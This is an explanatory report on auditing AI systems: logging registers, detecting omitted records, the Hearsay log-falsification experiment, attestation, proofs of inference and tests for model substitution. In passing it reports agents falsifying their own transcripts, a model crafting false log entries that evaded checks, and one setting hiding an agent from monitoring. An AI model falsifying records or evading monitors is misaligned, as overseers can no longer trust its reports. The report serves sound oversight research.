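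The operator then arranges a record's commitments in a Merkle tree so that it can reveal fields individually. In Reilly's example, a company registers an assistant that sorts customer support requests, and keeps ten fields hidden. A customer asks where the company processes its data. The company reveals two fields, the processing regions and the subcontractors, by sending the values, their salts and the Merkle proofs. The customer recomputes the commitments, follows the proofs to the root of the record, and confirms that this record is in the register, without learning anything about the other eight fields.

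The company also signs the response and includes the customer's name, which Reilly says makes a leak traceable. This protection looks weak, because the customer could pass on the value, the salt and the proof without the signature or name, and anyone could still check them against the register.

Salts also allow erasure. If the operator has to delete a value, it destroys every copy of the value and its salt, and adds an entry to the register that identifies the field and gives the reason. The commitment stays, so the rest of the register still passes every check, but nobody, including an auditor, can recover the value. An operator could abuse this to hide an awkward fact, and the auditor would have only the stated reason to go on.

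Fields with few possible values need particular care. Whether a system handles sensitive personal data is almost a yes-or-no question, so someone with the salt needs only a couple of guesses. Reilly warns that such values remain guessable after erasure. This is a danger only if a copy of the salt survives, for example in a forgotten backup, because a short list of possible values doesn't help someone who lacks the salt.

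Erasing a value also doesn't remove copies that people have already received, and the draft leaves open whether erasing the value but keeping its commitment satisfies a legal duty to erase. It therefore advises operators to keep personal data out of the register where possible. It also bans prompts and outputs, even as commitments, so a regulator could not use this register to check individual refusals.

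The flight recorder encrypts each event with a separate key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive only those three keys. But the recorder derives the keys from a single batch key, and anyone who obtains that key can read the whole batch. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that their scheme limits what an operator reveals voluntarily but does not limit what a subpoena can compel the operator to reveal.

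Reilly expects the most likely failure to be people taking a verified register as proof of a well-governed system, rather than broken cryptography. The draft therefore says that software displaying the results should avoid words such as "compliant", "approved" and "safe". It also forbids verifiers from reporting a record as verified if they couldn't check the outside timestamp, because the dates would then depend entirely on the operator's word.

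### Standards and proposals

RFC 9943 and the companion standard on receipts are the most established documents here. Both are Proposed Standards, so they went through public review and reflect the consensus of the IETF community. Neither was written for AI. The use cases in RFC 9943 come from software supply chains, where a company might register a list of a program's components, although Birkholz and colleagues say the design suits other supply chains too. To use the design for refusals, a provider has to treat each refusal as a statement about a product.

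The two AI drafts have no such standing. Each is one person's proposal and will expire in 2027 unless its author renews it. Reilly works for REM Technologies & Consulting, a Florida company. Reilly's draft is a first version and relies on another draft by the same author for its rules on outside timestamps and archives.

Kamimura is affiliated with the VeritasChain Standards Organization in Japan, which promotes the wider framework that includes the refusal format. The July version of that framework lists tamper-evident storage as a requirement of Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, but the article does not require it. The October draft on refusals, by contrast, states that following its advice does not by itself establish compliance with any regulation.

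That draft also reports little use of the format. Kamimura knows of no implementation by an outside organisation. VeritasChain has published a proof of concept, but nobody has assessed it against the draft's record definitions. No regulator, court or auditor has accepted an evidence pack containing these records in any proceeding.

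## Can an auditor tell what was left out?

An auditor who has only the operator's export usually can't tell what was left out. If the hypothetical image service never logs the 40 requests for which it produced harmful pictures, the 890 generations, 60 refusals and 10 errors in its export still add up to the 960 attempts listed there. The export then shows a 100% refusal rate for harmful requests, although the true rate is 60%.

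### Omission and later deletion

If the service instead logs all 1,000 requests on Monday, has an outside service timestamp the log at midnight, and deletes the 40 awkward requests on Thursday, the regulator could tell that something was missing but couldn't recover the contents. Kamimura points out that removing an attempt together with its outcome keeps the totals balanced. But the timestamp commits the provider to a log of 2,000 records, an attempt and an outcome for each request, and the remaining 1,920 can't reproduce the timestamped root.

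An outside checkpoint can't reveal events that were never recorded. Bindschaedler and colleagues' flight recorder detected every deletion in their tests, but they explicitly list completeness as a non-goal. The recorder protects the events that reach it but can't guarantee that all events do.

Some designs number the records so that a gap reveals a missing one. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) proposes this for AI agents, along with an independent custodian that holds the log and checks the chain before admitting each record. But the operator's own software still captures, numbers and signs each action, so an action it never captures gets no number and leaves no gap.

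Omissions can also be accidental. A service that answers the user first and writes its log afterwards will lose the record if it crashes in between. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, measured how much avoiding this slows a prototype that records each decision and returns a signed receipt. Waiting for every record to reach the disk raised the median delay from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds and cut throughput from about 27,000 requests a second to about 240. Users of an image service would hardly notice the delay, since a picture usually takes seconds to make, but the lower throughput could be a problem for a very busy one.

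### Two histories with the same log

Zhao proves that no analysis of the operator's own log can close this gap. The proof rests on a few assumptions:

- The audited party is the agent together with the team that runs it. It writes its own records and may sign them. It may leave out an action but never records one that it didn't take.
- An independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately records whatever passes through it. The audited party can't alter or forge those records.
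- If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave it.
- A complete record holds every event of its kind in its period.

Zhao uses "world" to mean any history of the period, including its records, that fits these assumptions. The auditor applies a rule that takes the records as input and returns "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". The rule is sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

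The central lemma concerns two worlds in which the rule reads the same records, although the claim is true in one and false in the other. A sound rule must return "undecidable" in both. The proof takes three steps:

1. The rule reads the same records in both worlds, so it returns the same verdict in both.
2. "Supported" would be wrong in the world where the claim is false.
3. "Contradicted" would be wrong in the world where the claim is true.

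The image service fits this pattern. In one scenario, it received 960 requests and refused all 60 harmful ones. In the other, it received 1,000 requests, produced harmful pictures for 40 of them and never logged those 40. The regulator receives the same file either way, so it can't tell from the file whether the service refused every harmful request.

Zhao then generalises the result. If, whatever happened, one more violation could have occurred without changing any independent record the auditor reads, then no sound rule ever allows the auditor to conclude that the claim is supported. Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints on the operator's own entries don't help, because an omitted action changes none of them.

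Refuting a claim takes much less, because a proven violation is part of every world that fits the records, whatever else is missing.

The assumption that the audited party never invents actions is generous, given that OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own transcripts. Without it, the impossibility result would still hold, since even more histories would fit the same records, but some refutations would be weaker. If the only sign of a violation is an entry in the agent's own log, the auditor should look for a second source, although a company rarely has reason to fabricate evidence against itself.

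A bigger problem is that the writers Zhao calls independent can be other teams in the same firm. Their records may expose an agent, or a team that is hiding something from its employer. But a regulator that distrusts the whole firm can't rely on them, because the firm controls both sets of records. It would need a record from outside the firm, such as one from the message recipient's email provider.

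### The email case in five states

Zhao's invented email case shows how the auditor's verdict changes with the evidence. A firm's policy says that before the agent emails an attachment outside the firm, a signed-in person must approve a permission that names the recipient and the attachment. The auditor wants to know whether every such email in March complied.

| State | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
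| A | The agent's settings only | March claim undecidable |
| B | Three logs that agree about one email | That email complied |
| C | An email with no permission in a complete permission log | That email broke the policy; March claim contradicted |
| D | An email with no permission on record, and part of the permission log lost | Undecidable for that email |
| E | A signed agent log with three emails and a gateway log with four | Undecidable for the fourth email |

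In state A, the settings include an approval step but let the agent write to any address, although its task involves only one outside lawyer. That risk is worth reporting, but the settings don't show what the agent sent.

State B has much better evidence. The permission server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11, and the mail gateway logged delivery of the same attachment to the same recipient at 10:02:15. The agent's log agrees with both. These records establish that this one email was approved and delivered, but not what else happened in March.

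State C is the email to a press address, for which the agent's log holds only a confirmation from the chat window. The violation is a missing permission, so an auditor can establish it only if the permission log is complete. If the log might have lost entries, the permission may have been granted and its record lost.

This happens in state D. The firm lost an hour of the permission log while moving its storage, and the agent's entry for an email from that hour lists no permission. Zhao warns that reporting a violation would be an error, because a permission may have existed. The auditor should report the lost log as a separate finding.

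This is logically right, but it could reward a firm for losing records that would have counted against it. Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record doesn't show what happened. One answer, found in US securities law, is to penalise the loss itself. In the JPMorgan case, the regulator did not have to prove what each missing message said.

The fourth email in state E has no matching permission either, but the verdict differs from state C because nobody knows who sent it. The gateway records only the account, which people also use. If the gateway had logged which program sent each email, the auditor could determine who sent this one.

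The email in state C alone refutes the firm's claim about March. Without that email, the claim would still be unsupported until the auditor had matched every relevant delivery in the gateway's log to a permission. Zhao has not tested the method on real records, but proposes a trial in which researchers would plant known violations, remove some of the evidence and score the verdicts.

### An experiment with real agent software

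In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on working software. An AI agent runs inside a program called a harness, which passes messages between the model and its tools and writes the log. They added a hash chain to the log of aider, a harness for writing code, and then made aider log falsely in 28 runs. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model never produced.

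Aider's hash chain flagged none of the 28 faults, but a second log that the researchers kept outside the harness exposed them all. The chain missed them, as the theory predicts, because it shows only that nobody has changed the log since aider wrote it. The second log's result comes from the easiest of the paper's tests, since the researchers knew in advance what was false.

The outside log records activity at two points that the harness can't avoid. One part records every message to and from the model, and the other records which processes start and which files change on the computer. Software then compares the outside log with the harness's own log. Anything that appears only in the outside log is an omission from the harness's log, and anything that appears only in the harness's log is an invention or a rewrite.

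Both parts were necessary. In one test, the model had received false information, so the log of its messages contained the same falsehood. The process log exposed it in all 11 runs where this happened.

For a more realistic test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before collecting records of 84 new runs and altering copies of 66 of them. The comparison caught 64 of the 66 alterations, including 29 of 30 omissions, and did not flag invented material in any of the 84 unaltered records.

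It also found a fault that nobody had planted: SWE-agent, a widely used harness, had saved incomplete logs in 19 of its 28 runs. These logs looked orderly and contained nothing false. When the model's reply contained several actions at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection.

False alarms were a bigger problem in an earlier test. With only the exceptions the researchers had named beforehand, the comparison flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. Most of these false alarms occurred because the harness never sends the last tool output of a run back to the model, so the outside log of messages had nothing to match it. The researchers had made an exception for this in one log format and later extended it to two more. With every exception applied, the number of false alarms fell to one. An auditor would therefore need rules fitted to each log format, and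 would have to settle them before reading the evidence.

The researchers also gave an AI model the comparison rules and asked it to add false entries that would pass. Of its 100 attempts, 35 got past the original check. A stricter version caught all 50 attempts in the second round, but it flagged two of 21 unaltered records from one harness that the original check had passed.

Reading the harness's log more carefully is a poor substitute for a second log. The best-performing of three AI models flagged 49% of altered records and 5% of unaltered ones, while panels of three people flagged 37% and 10%. Omissions were especially hard to detect. When the researchers asked the same model whether aider's logs were faithful, it rejected 7 of the 14 with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones.

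Few operators are likely to have a second log to compare. Dai and colleagues used an AI model to examine 16 frameworks for building agents and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. A second model from another company gave the same verdict on 15 of the 16 and also found none that met the standard.

The experiments covered five harnesses and 14 tasks of at most seven minutes each, so they provide little evidence about agents that work for days. The researchers also ran the outside log themselves and assumed that whoever runs it is honest, but an operator that controls both logs could change both.

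The company that supplies the model can sometimes solve this problem, because it keeps its own copies of the messages. The researchers retrieved the supplier's copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs, and the copies matched the outside log exactly. A firm that buys its model from another company may therefore have an independent record without having planned for one. The image provider would not have such a record if it ran its own model.

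### Records kept by somebody else

The image service could route all its traffic through a gateway that another company runs. If the gateway logged 1,000 requests and the export held 960, the regulator would know that 40 were missing.

Zhao recommends reconciling the two logs entry by entry in both directions. Comparing totals isn't enough, since an invented request could offset an omitted one. Matching entries requires an identifier that appears in both logs, plus the details that determine an action's effect, such as an email's recipient. For the image service, the gateway would need to record at least a hash of each prompt and whether the service returned a picture. Judging whether a missing request was harmful would also require its text or the picture.

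The gateway is only useful if traffic can't go around it. In the 84-run test, Dai and colleagues confined each agent to a network whose only exit was the logging point, and no other outside connection succeeded. This is much easier to do for a single test machine than for a company with a website, several apps and servers in many countries. Kamimura suggests that signed reports from hardware could help with requests that never reach the log, but says these reports alone don't show that the log contains every request.

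A gateway also creates a second store of sensitive data. Zhao would limit that store to the fields needed for the verdict and restrict who can read them and for how long. The outside log in the *Hearsay* experiments recorded much more. It needed at least 1.08 times the storage of the records it checked, and took up 2.78 times their storage in the form the researchers kept.

Users can hold evidence too. Beshane's prototype gives the sender of a request a signed receipt, which the sender can later use to challenge the operator to produce the matching record. This could work well for a job applicant who suspects that a hiring tool has lost an application. It would work less well for the image service, because the people who asked for the 40 harmful pictures have little reason to come forward. Users also get no receipt if their requests bypass the part of the system that issues receipts.

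In another arrangement, the service that receives an agent's action writes the receipt. For example, an airline might sign a receipt for a ticket that an agent booked. *Notarized Agents* (2026) develops this idea but notes that if the agent's owner asks a log for all the receipts from one week, the owner can't tell whether the log's operator has held some back. The owner could download and search the whole log, but that takes a lot of resources. Alternatively, the receipts could go to several independent logs, which would all have to collude to hide a receipt.

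### Signed statements of coverage

An operator can also leave out an entire system. Reilly's proposed register of an organisation's AI systems addresses this with a signed statement of what the register covers, which the organisation should publish at least every quarter. The statement includes:

- the companies, departments and purchasing channels covered
- how the organisation looks for AI systems, and over what period
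- the gaps it knows about
- the number of active systems registered
- the role responsible for the statement

Suppose a company signs a statement that its register of AI systems covers every department. The statement doesn't help a regulator detect a missing system, but if the regulator later finds an unregistered hiring tool in one department, the company can't say that the register was never meant to include that department. Without the statement, the regulator would have to argue about what the register was for.

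How a company looks for its AI systems matters as much as the scope. A company may ask its departments to report the systems they use. Reilly allows this but advises readers to treat it as weak evidence of completeness. The draft suggests comparing the register with payments to suppliers, the outside services that the company's network contacts, and the list of applications that staff can log in to. The company usually holds these records too, but it created them for other purposes, so it is less likely to have shaped them with the register in mind.

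A similar statement could accompany a log of requests. For Grok, the statement would have needed to specify whether the log covered the app and website as well as public posts on X. Reporters tested all three, so a log of public posts alone would have missed much of what they found.

### Requests planted by the auditor

If no independent record exists, an auditor can create one. The auditor sends the image service harmful requests from accounts that look ordinary, keeps a copy of each request and reply, and later looks for them in the export. Kamimura's format includes a hash of every prompt, so the auditor can hash its own prompts and search for matches. The prompts should have unusual wording so that no other user's request produces the same hash.

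The service refuses 60% of harmful requests and omits the rest from its log. If the auditor plants six, the omission escapes notice only if the service happens to refuse all six:

`0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047`

The auditor therefore has about a 95% chance of catching the omission. This assumes that the planted requests are as likely to succeed as other harmful requests, and that their outcomes are independent. Six versions of the same request would give much weaker evidence, because the filter would probably treat them alike.

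Whether an auditor finds the omission depends heavily on which requests they plant. Only 4% of the day's requests are missing from the log, and all of the missing ones are harmful. An auditor who planted only harmless requests would never find the omission, and one who copied the ordinary mix of traffic would need to plant many more than six.

| Requests planted | Chance of missing the omission |
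|---|---|
| 6 harmful | 5% |
| 9 harmful | 1% |
| 6 from the ordinary mix | 78% |
| 74 from the ordinary mix | 5% |
| Any number of harmless ones | 100% |

Rare omissions are harder to find. If the service left out only one harmful request in 100, the auditor would need to plant 299 harmful requests to have a 95% chance of catching at least one omission.

If a planted request returns a harmful picture, the claim that the service refuses all harmful requests is false, whatever the log contains. The regulator can then check the exported log for a record of the picture. If the record is there, the provider's filter failed but the provider logged the failure. If it is missing, the regulator has reason to doubt everything else in the file.

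The calculation fails if the operator can recognise the auditor's requests, because it could then log all of those and still omit others. A test in June also provides no direct evidence about a log from March, because the auditor can't plant requests retroactively. But an operator that doesn't know when the next test will come may keep better records throughout the year.

### Nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. Under most safeguards agreements, a country declares all its nuclear material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that none of it goes into weapons. Until 1991 the IAEA concentrated on declared material at declared sites. This was habit rather than a legal requirement, since the countries that negotiated the standard agreement had rejected a proposal to limit inspections to reported material.

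Before the Gulf War, inspectors visited the declared facilities at Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. Those facilities took up not much more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992). Thorne served on the team that the IAEA set up after the war, when the United Nations Security Council ordered much broader inspections.

The first inspectors soon found most of the declared material, including fuel that Iraq had moved during the bombing and buried on farmland. Iraq's declarations were therefore fairly accurate about the material they covered. But in July 1991 Iraq admitted to nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported, and to secret uranium enrichment programmes.

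Evidence from outside the declarations led to this admission. Inspectors noticed that a supposed transformer factory at Tarmiya had a far larger electricity supply than it would need. Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha just after the first inspection team left, and the discs turned out to be magnets for enriching uranium.

These discoveries led to a new model agreement in 1997, the Additional Protocol. According to *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol*, it requires countries to declare more and makes explicit that the IAEA aims to provide assurance that no undeclared material or activities exist.

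The IAEA's published conclusions now reflect the difference. In 2024, 137 countries had both a full safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol. For 75 of them, the IAEA concluded that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". For another 61, it reached this conclusion only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether they had anything undeclared. In 2025, according to a statement by the EU, it could not draw any conclusion about material that Iran had previously declared at several facilities.

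AI auditors could word their reports in the same way. A regulator that has checked the image service's export might report that the logged requests are unaltered and consistent, but that it has reached no conclusion about unlogged ones.

The comparison works less well for finding the omission. Enriching uranium takes large buildings, special equipment and a lot of electricity, which an inspector can notice. A secret training run for a large AI model might leave similar signs, because it needs many chips and a lot of power. But the 40 unlogged pictures would have used perhaps a few minutes of computing time, too little to notice on an electricity bill.

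## Can outsiders confirm which system produced the records?

Even a complete log could describe a different system from the one the public uses. In Kamimura's refusal format, for example, the model name is only what the provider's software writes. If the image service wrote "version 4" in its records while version 3 answered the requests, every signature and receipt would still be valid.

Providers have reasons to name the wrong model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways to save money at a customer's expense, such as switching to a smaller model at busy times, dropping the earlier part of a long conversation, or quantising the model, which means storing its weights less precisely. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined companies that resell access to AI models. One charged the official price for GPT-5, but its answers had the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a cheap open-source model. A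 regulator also has to consider that a provider might run a more cautious model during inspections than the one it gives customers.

Asking a model what it is doesn't reliably identify it. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave three models from companies other than Meta a hidden instruction to call themselves LLaMA, a Meta model, and they usually did.

Better evidence can come from hardware that signs a report on the software it runs, from a mathematical proof that a particular model produced an output, or from statistical tests on the answers. The hardware reports and the proofs require the provider's cooperation. Anyone with ordinary access can collect answers to test, though most tests also require a copy of the model.

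### Signed reports from hardware

Remote attestation is a signed report from hardware about which software is running on it. Suppose the image service runs in an enclave, a part of a server that the chip isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operator's own administrators. A regulator could then check the service in four steps:

1. As the enclave starts, the chip computes hashes of the software it loads. That software hashes the model's weights before using them.
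2. The regulator sends a new random number, so that the operator can't reply with an old report.
3. The chip signs the hashes and the random number with a key that nobody is supposed to be able to extract.
4. The regulator checks the signature with the chip maker's public key and compares the hashes with a list of approved values.

If everything matches, a genuine chip has started the approved software with the approved weights. But a hash doesn't show what a program does. Somebody has to inspect the source code and confirm that it produces a program with that hash. Otherwise, the regulator will only know that the operator is running the same unknown software as last time.

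The report also describes the system only at the start, when the hashes are taken. Those hashes stay the same even if an intruder exploits a bug in the approved program an hour later. Kamimura therefore treats attestation as evidence about the environment in which a system ran, and wants separate records of the system's decisions.

Attestation can strengthen those records too. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, by noze, describes a scheme that Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs sketched in 2025, in which a server releases cryptographic keys only to a machine whose hashes match the expected values. A company could guard its log-signing key the same way. A valid signature would then show that approved software wrote the record. That software could also add the hash of the model it had loaded, so outsiders would no longer have to rely only on the operator's word for the model's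 name.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, put the audit inside an enclave. The auditor uploads encrypted test questions and the provider uploads an encrypted model, so the provider can't prepare for the questions and the auditor can't copy the model. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score in a transparency log, with a signed report that links the score to the hashes of the model and the test. Later, a member of the public can send a prompt to an enclave that loads only a model with the same hash. The enclave returns the answer with another signed report that covers the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit score.

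One test used Llama 3.1, a small language model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). The model ran on Amazon's enclaves, which had no access to the graphics processors (GPUs) that normally run AI models.

| | Enclave, no GPU | No enclave, no GPU | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
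| Score on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The audited version cost about 48 times as much as ordinary use. The enclave roughly doubled the cost, and most of the rest of the gap came from running without a GPU. The paper reports an overhead of 21.7 times relative to a GPU, but that figure is for the two machines without enclaves.

The researchers also had to quantise the model to fit it into the enclave, which probably explains part of the lower score. Their design lets an enclave certify that the quantised version derives from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. A provider that audits the quantised version and serves the full one would still need to show that the audit results apply to the model it serves.

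Newer hardware removes most of the slowdown. Cai and colleagues ran a similar model on an NVIDIA H100, a GPU with its own protected mode. The protection cut tokens per second by 15% with a single request and by less than 3% with 64 requests at once. The slowdown is therefore a poor excuse for not offering attestation. Providers may be more reluctant to publish the software that surrounds their models, but outsiders can learn little from the hashes without it.

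Physical access is a harder problem. Attestation is reliable only if nobody can tamper with the chip or extract its key, but the operator being checked usually has the server in its own building and has plenty of time to try. In 2025 researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat several of these protections. NVIDIA lists "sophisticated physical attacks" as outside what the H100's protection covers, according to noze. Having an independent company host the servers would help. Schnabl and colleagues also suggest repeating an audit on chips from several makers, so that each reader can rely on the maker they trust, but a flaw in any one of the chips could then leak the model or the test questions.

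Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for a phone, shows that attestation can work in a mass-market product. Apple lists the hashes of the servers' software in a public transparency log and publishes the software for researchers to inspect. Before sending a request, a user's phone automatically encrypts it so that only servers running listed software can read it. But Apple designs the chips, writes the software and runs the service, so a user who distrusts Apple gains less than one who worries about a rogue employee or a hacker. Apple also built the system to protect privacy, which doesn't ensure that the answers are good.

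### Proofs that a model produced an output

A cryptographic proof can replace trust in a chip maker with mathematics. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, much like a hash. For each answer, it then proves a statement of this form:

`y = F(W, x, r)`

Here W is the committed weights, x the prompt, r the random seed used to choose among likely words, F the exact calculation, and y the answer. In a zero-knowledge proof, the checker learns that the statement is true without learning the weights.

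The proof turns the calculation into a huge set of equations between whole numbers, and the provider commits to every intermediate value before it knows how the checker will test them. Random numbers that the provider can't choose then combine the equations into a few that are quick to check. Two different polynomials agree at only a few points, so if even one equation is false, the combined equations will almost certainly fail at a random point. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) calculates an error bound of 2⁻¹⁰³ for one such system.

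Until recently these proofs were practical only for small models. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, handled models the size of GPT-2, a 2019 model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion parameters. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, which it built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Solberg published Sable the same month.

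| System | Model | Time to prove | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | About 22 seconds | Not given |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds | 0.2 MB |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches | 19 MB |

FlashProve is much faster than an earlier system, VerInf, though their times come from different machines and are only roughly comparable. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the model that FlashProve uses. That model activates only about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, which reduces the computation to be proved. Checking a FlashProve proof takes about 21 seconds on a single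 processor thread, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

Proving an answer still takes much more computation than producing it. FlashProve uses 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary software needs to process the same text. Solberg puts a Sable proof of a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents, so proving 1,000 such requests would cost about $64. A regulator could reduce the cost by asking for proofs of a random sample. None of these systems covers image generators, so the example here has to be a chatbot.

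Sable also isn't zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model. Sable therefore suits open-weight models, whose weights anybody can download. FlashProve hides the weights but not the model's architecture.

The biggest practical difficulty is that companies don't normally run their models in whole numbers. They use rounded decimals, and the rounding can change with the hardware or with how many other requests the machine is handling. Sable and FlashProve prove the output of a whole-number version instead. Solberg reports that FlashProve's version picks a different most likely token from the ordinary model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If the disagreements at the lower rate were independent, the chance that 50 tokens in a row all match would be about 3%:

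`0.932⁵⁰ ≈ 0.03`

Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that, unsurprisingly, none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number model throughout. An honest provider would fail such a check unless it served the whole-number version to the public. Sable's version seems good enough for public use in some cases. With two newer Qwen models, it scored within 1.7 points of the ordinary model on tests of knowledge and arithmetic.

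A proof may also cover less than a reader assumes. By default, FlashProve checks only one token of each reply. An optional setting checks every token, but by a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and a reply that the provider cut short passes as complete. Sable covers both the sampling and where the reply stops.

Song instead leaves the provider's normal software unchanged. The provider commits to the model, its number format, its hidden instructions and its rule for choosing words. A proof then checks random parts of the calculation, allowing for rounding. The tolerance is wide. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the work, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth would make proofs about 6.6 times as expensive. Song reasons that the common ways to save money, such as sending a whole request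 to a cheaper model, spoil far more than half of the calculation. This is reasonable for a customer worried about value, but a regulator might care about one altered sentence, which the scheme isn't designed to catch. Song has tested complete proofs only on small models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters.

Software mistakes are another risk. Anthropic's team proved the security of FlashProve's protocol in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and also wrote a slow verifier in Lean. The faster verifier intended for everyday use has no such guarantee, although the two verifiers agreed on every test proof. Help Net Security reports that the team doesn't promise an exact match between the paper, the Lean version and the running code. Anthropic has released FlashProve as a research prototype that it doesn't maintain, and has announced no plan to use it for Claude.

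If a provider did use such proofs, a regulator could not check them with an ordinary export of refusals alone. The regulator would need the text of both the prompt and the reply, but Kamimura's format stores only a hash of the prompt. The user who sent the prompt could supply its text, or the provider would have to store it somewhere else.

### Testing whether an interface serves the stated model

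An auditor without the provider's help can compare the answers from a public interface with those from a trusted copy of the model. Two answers to the same prompt usually differ even when both come from the same model, because models choose words partly at random. The auditor therefore compares two collections of answers. Cai and colleagues describe a two-sample test that works like this:

1. Send the same prompts to the interface and to the trusted copy, with the same settings.
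2. Count how many positions have the same token in each pair of answers. Average this similarity, S, for pairs within each collection and for pairs that mix the two.
3. Calculate the difference D between the collections.
4. Shuffle all the answers into two random piles and recalculate D. Repeat this 1,000 times.
5. If the real D is larger than 95% of the shuffled values, conclude that the models differ.

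`D = S(interface, interface) + S(copy, copy) − 2 × S(interface, copy)`

If both collections come from the same model, mixed pairs are about as similar as pairs from within one collection, and D is close to zero. Mixed pairs are less similar when the models differ, which raises D.

The test did badly when Cai and colleagues replaced models with quantised versions. For smaller models, it detected the change less than 20% of the time, even when the quantised version gave every answer. For larger models, it did no better than chance when the quantised version gave only a fifth of the answers.

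False alarms are also a risk, because two honest companies can serve the same model with different software, randomness settings or hidden instructions. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to various services with the randomness turned off, and the answers never exactly matched those from their own copies of the models.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that allows for such differences. The test uses the trusted copy to score how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. Honest changes of settings tend to shift the scores of all the answers together, so the test adjusts for the shift and counts the answers that still look very unusual. If there are more than honest variation would explain, the test raises an alarm.

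The simulated companies secretly sent some requests to another model while claiming to serve Qwen3.8-27B. The figures below give the chance of an alarm after 200 ordinary requests.

| Model that secretly answered | 5% of requests | 10% of requests | 25% of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 69% | 99% | 100% |
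| Qwen3.6-27B, from another company | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The test is good at telling a model apart from models in other families but poor at telling it apart from its own previous release. This is a serious gap for a regulator, because a provider could quietly go back to that release and still pass. The last two rows involve the same older model served by different companies, and they suggest that how a company runs a model can matter as much as which model it is.

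The false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 interfaces that the researchers classed as honest. They couldn't be certain that all 26 were, because they relied on what the companies advertised and a short check of the interfaces' settings. When they adjusted two older tests to tolerate the same honest variation, neither reached a 10% detection rate on any of the main substitutions. One audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took a few minutes on a GPU.

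An alarm also doesn't show what caused it. One company, which discloses that it adds hidden instructions, triggered the alarm in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. A regulator might well want to know about such instructions, but they aren't evidence of a different model.

These detection rates all assume that the provider diverts requests at random. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a provider could recognise an auditor's specially constructed prompts and send them to the genuine model. Natural-looking prompts are harder to recognise. A provider could also divert requests by subject. If it sent only requests about weapons to a less careful model, an auditor's two hundred questions about cooking and homework would never reach that model.

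The main limit on checking frontier models is that the auditor needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison. A copy is easy to get for open-weight models, but companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models secret. The European Commission may ask providers for model weights, so it could in principle run its own copy and compare. Most other outsiders could only compare an interface's current answers with its past ones, which might reveal a change but can't show that the model was originally the stated one.

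### Changes around the model and after the check

The operator of the image service could attest one server honestly and send the requests it wants to hide to another. The attested server's log might then be complete and still leave out the 40 harmful pictures. Apple prevents this by making the user's device refuse to communicate with unlisted servers, but an ordinary web browser does not make this check.

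A proof leaves a similar gap because, as Song explains, it shows that the provider holds a valid calculation leading to the answer, but not which machine did the work. Song adds that a provider saves nothing by doing the calculation afterwards. That reassures a customer who fears being overcharged, but a provider may think the extra calculation worthwhile if it misleads a regulator. A provider could send itself 60 harmful prompts, prove that the stated model refused them all, and submit the results as if the prompts came from the public. The regulator would need prompts from real users or from its own test accounts to rule this out.

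Even when the right model answers, other software may determine what the user sees. A provider can switch off the filter that scans requests for forbidden words without changing the model's weights or their hash. Attestation can cover the filter's code if that code is part of the measured software, but it may miss a list of forbidden words that the filter loads later. Settings matter as much as code, as in the METR test, where changing one setting hid an Anthropic agent from monitoring.

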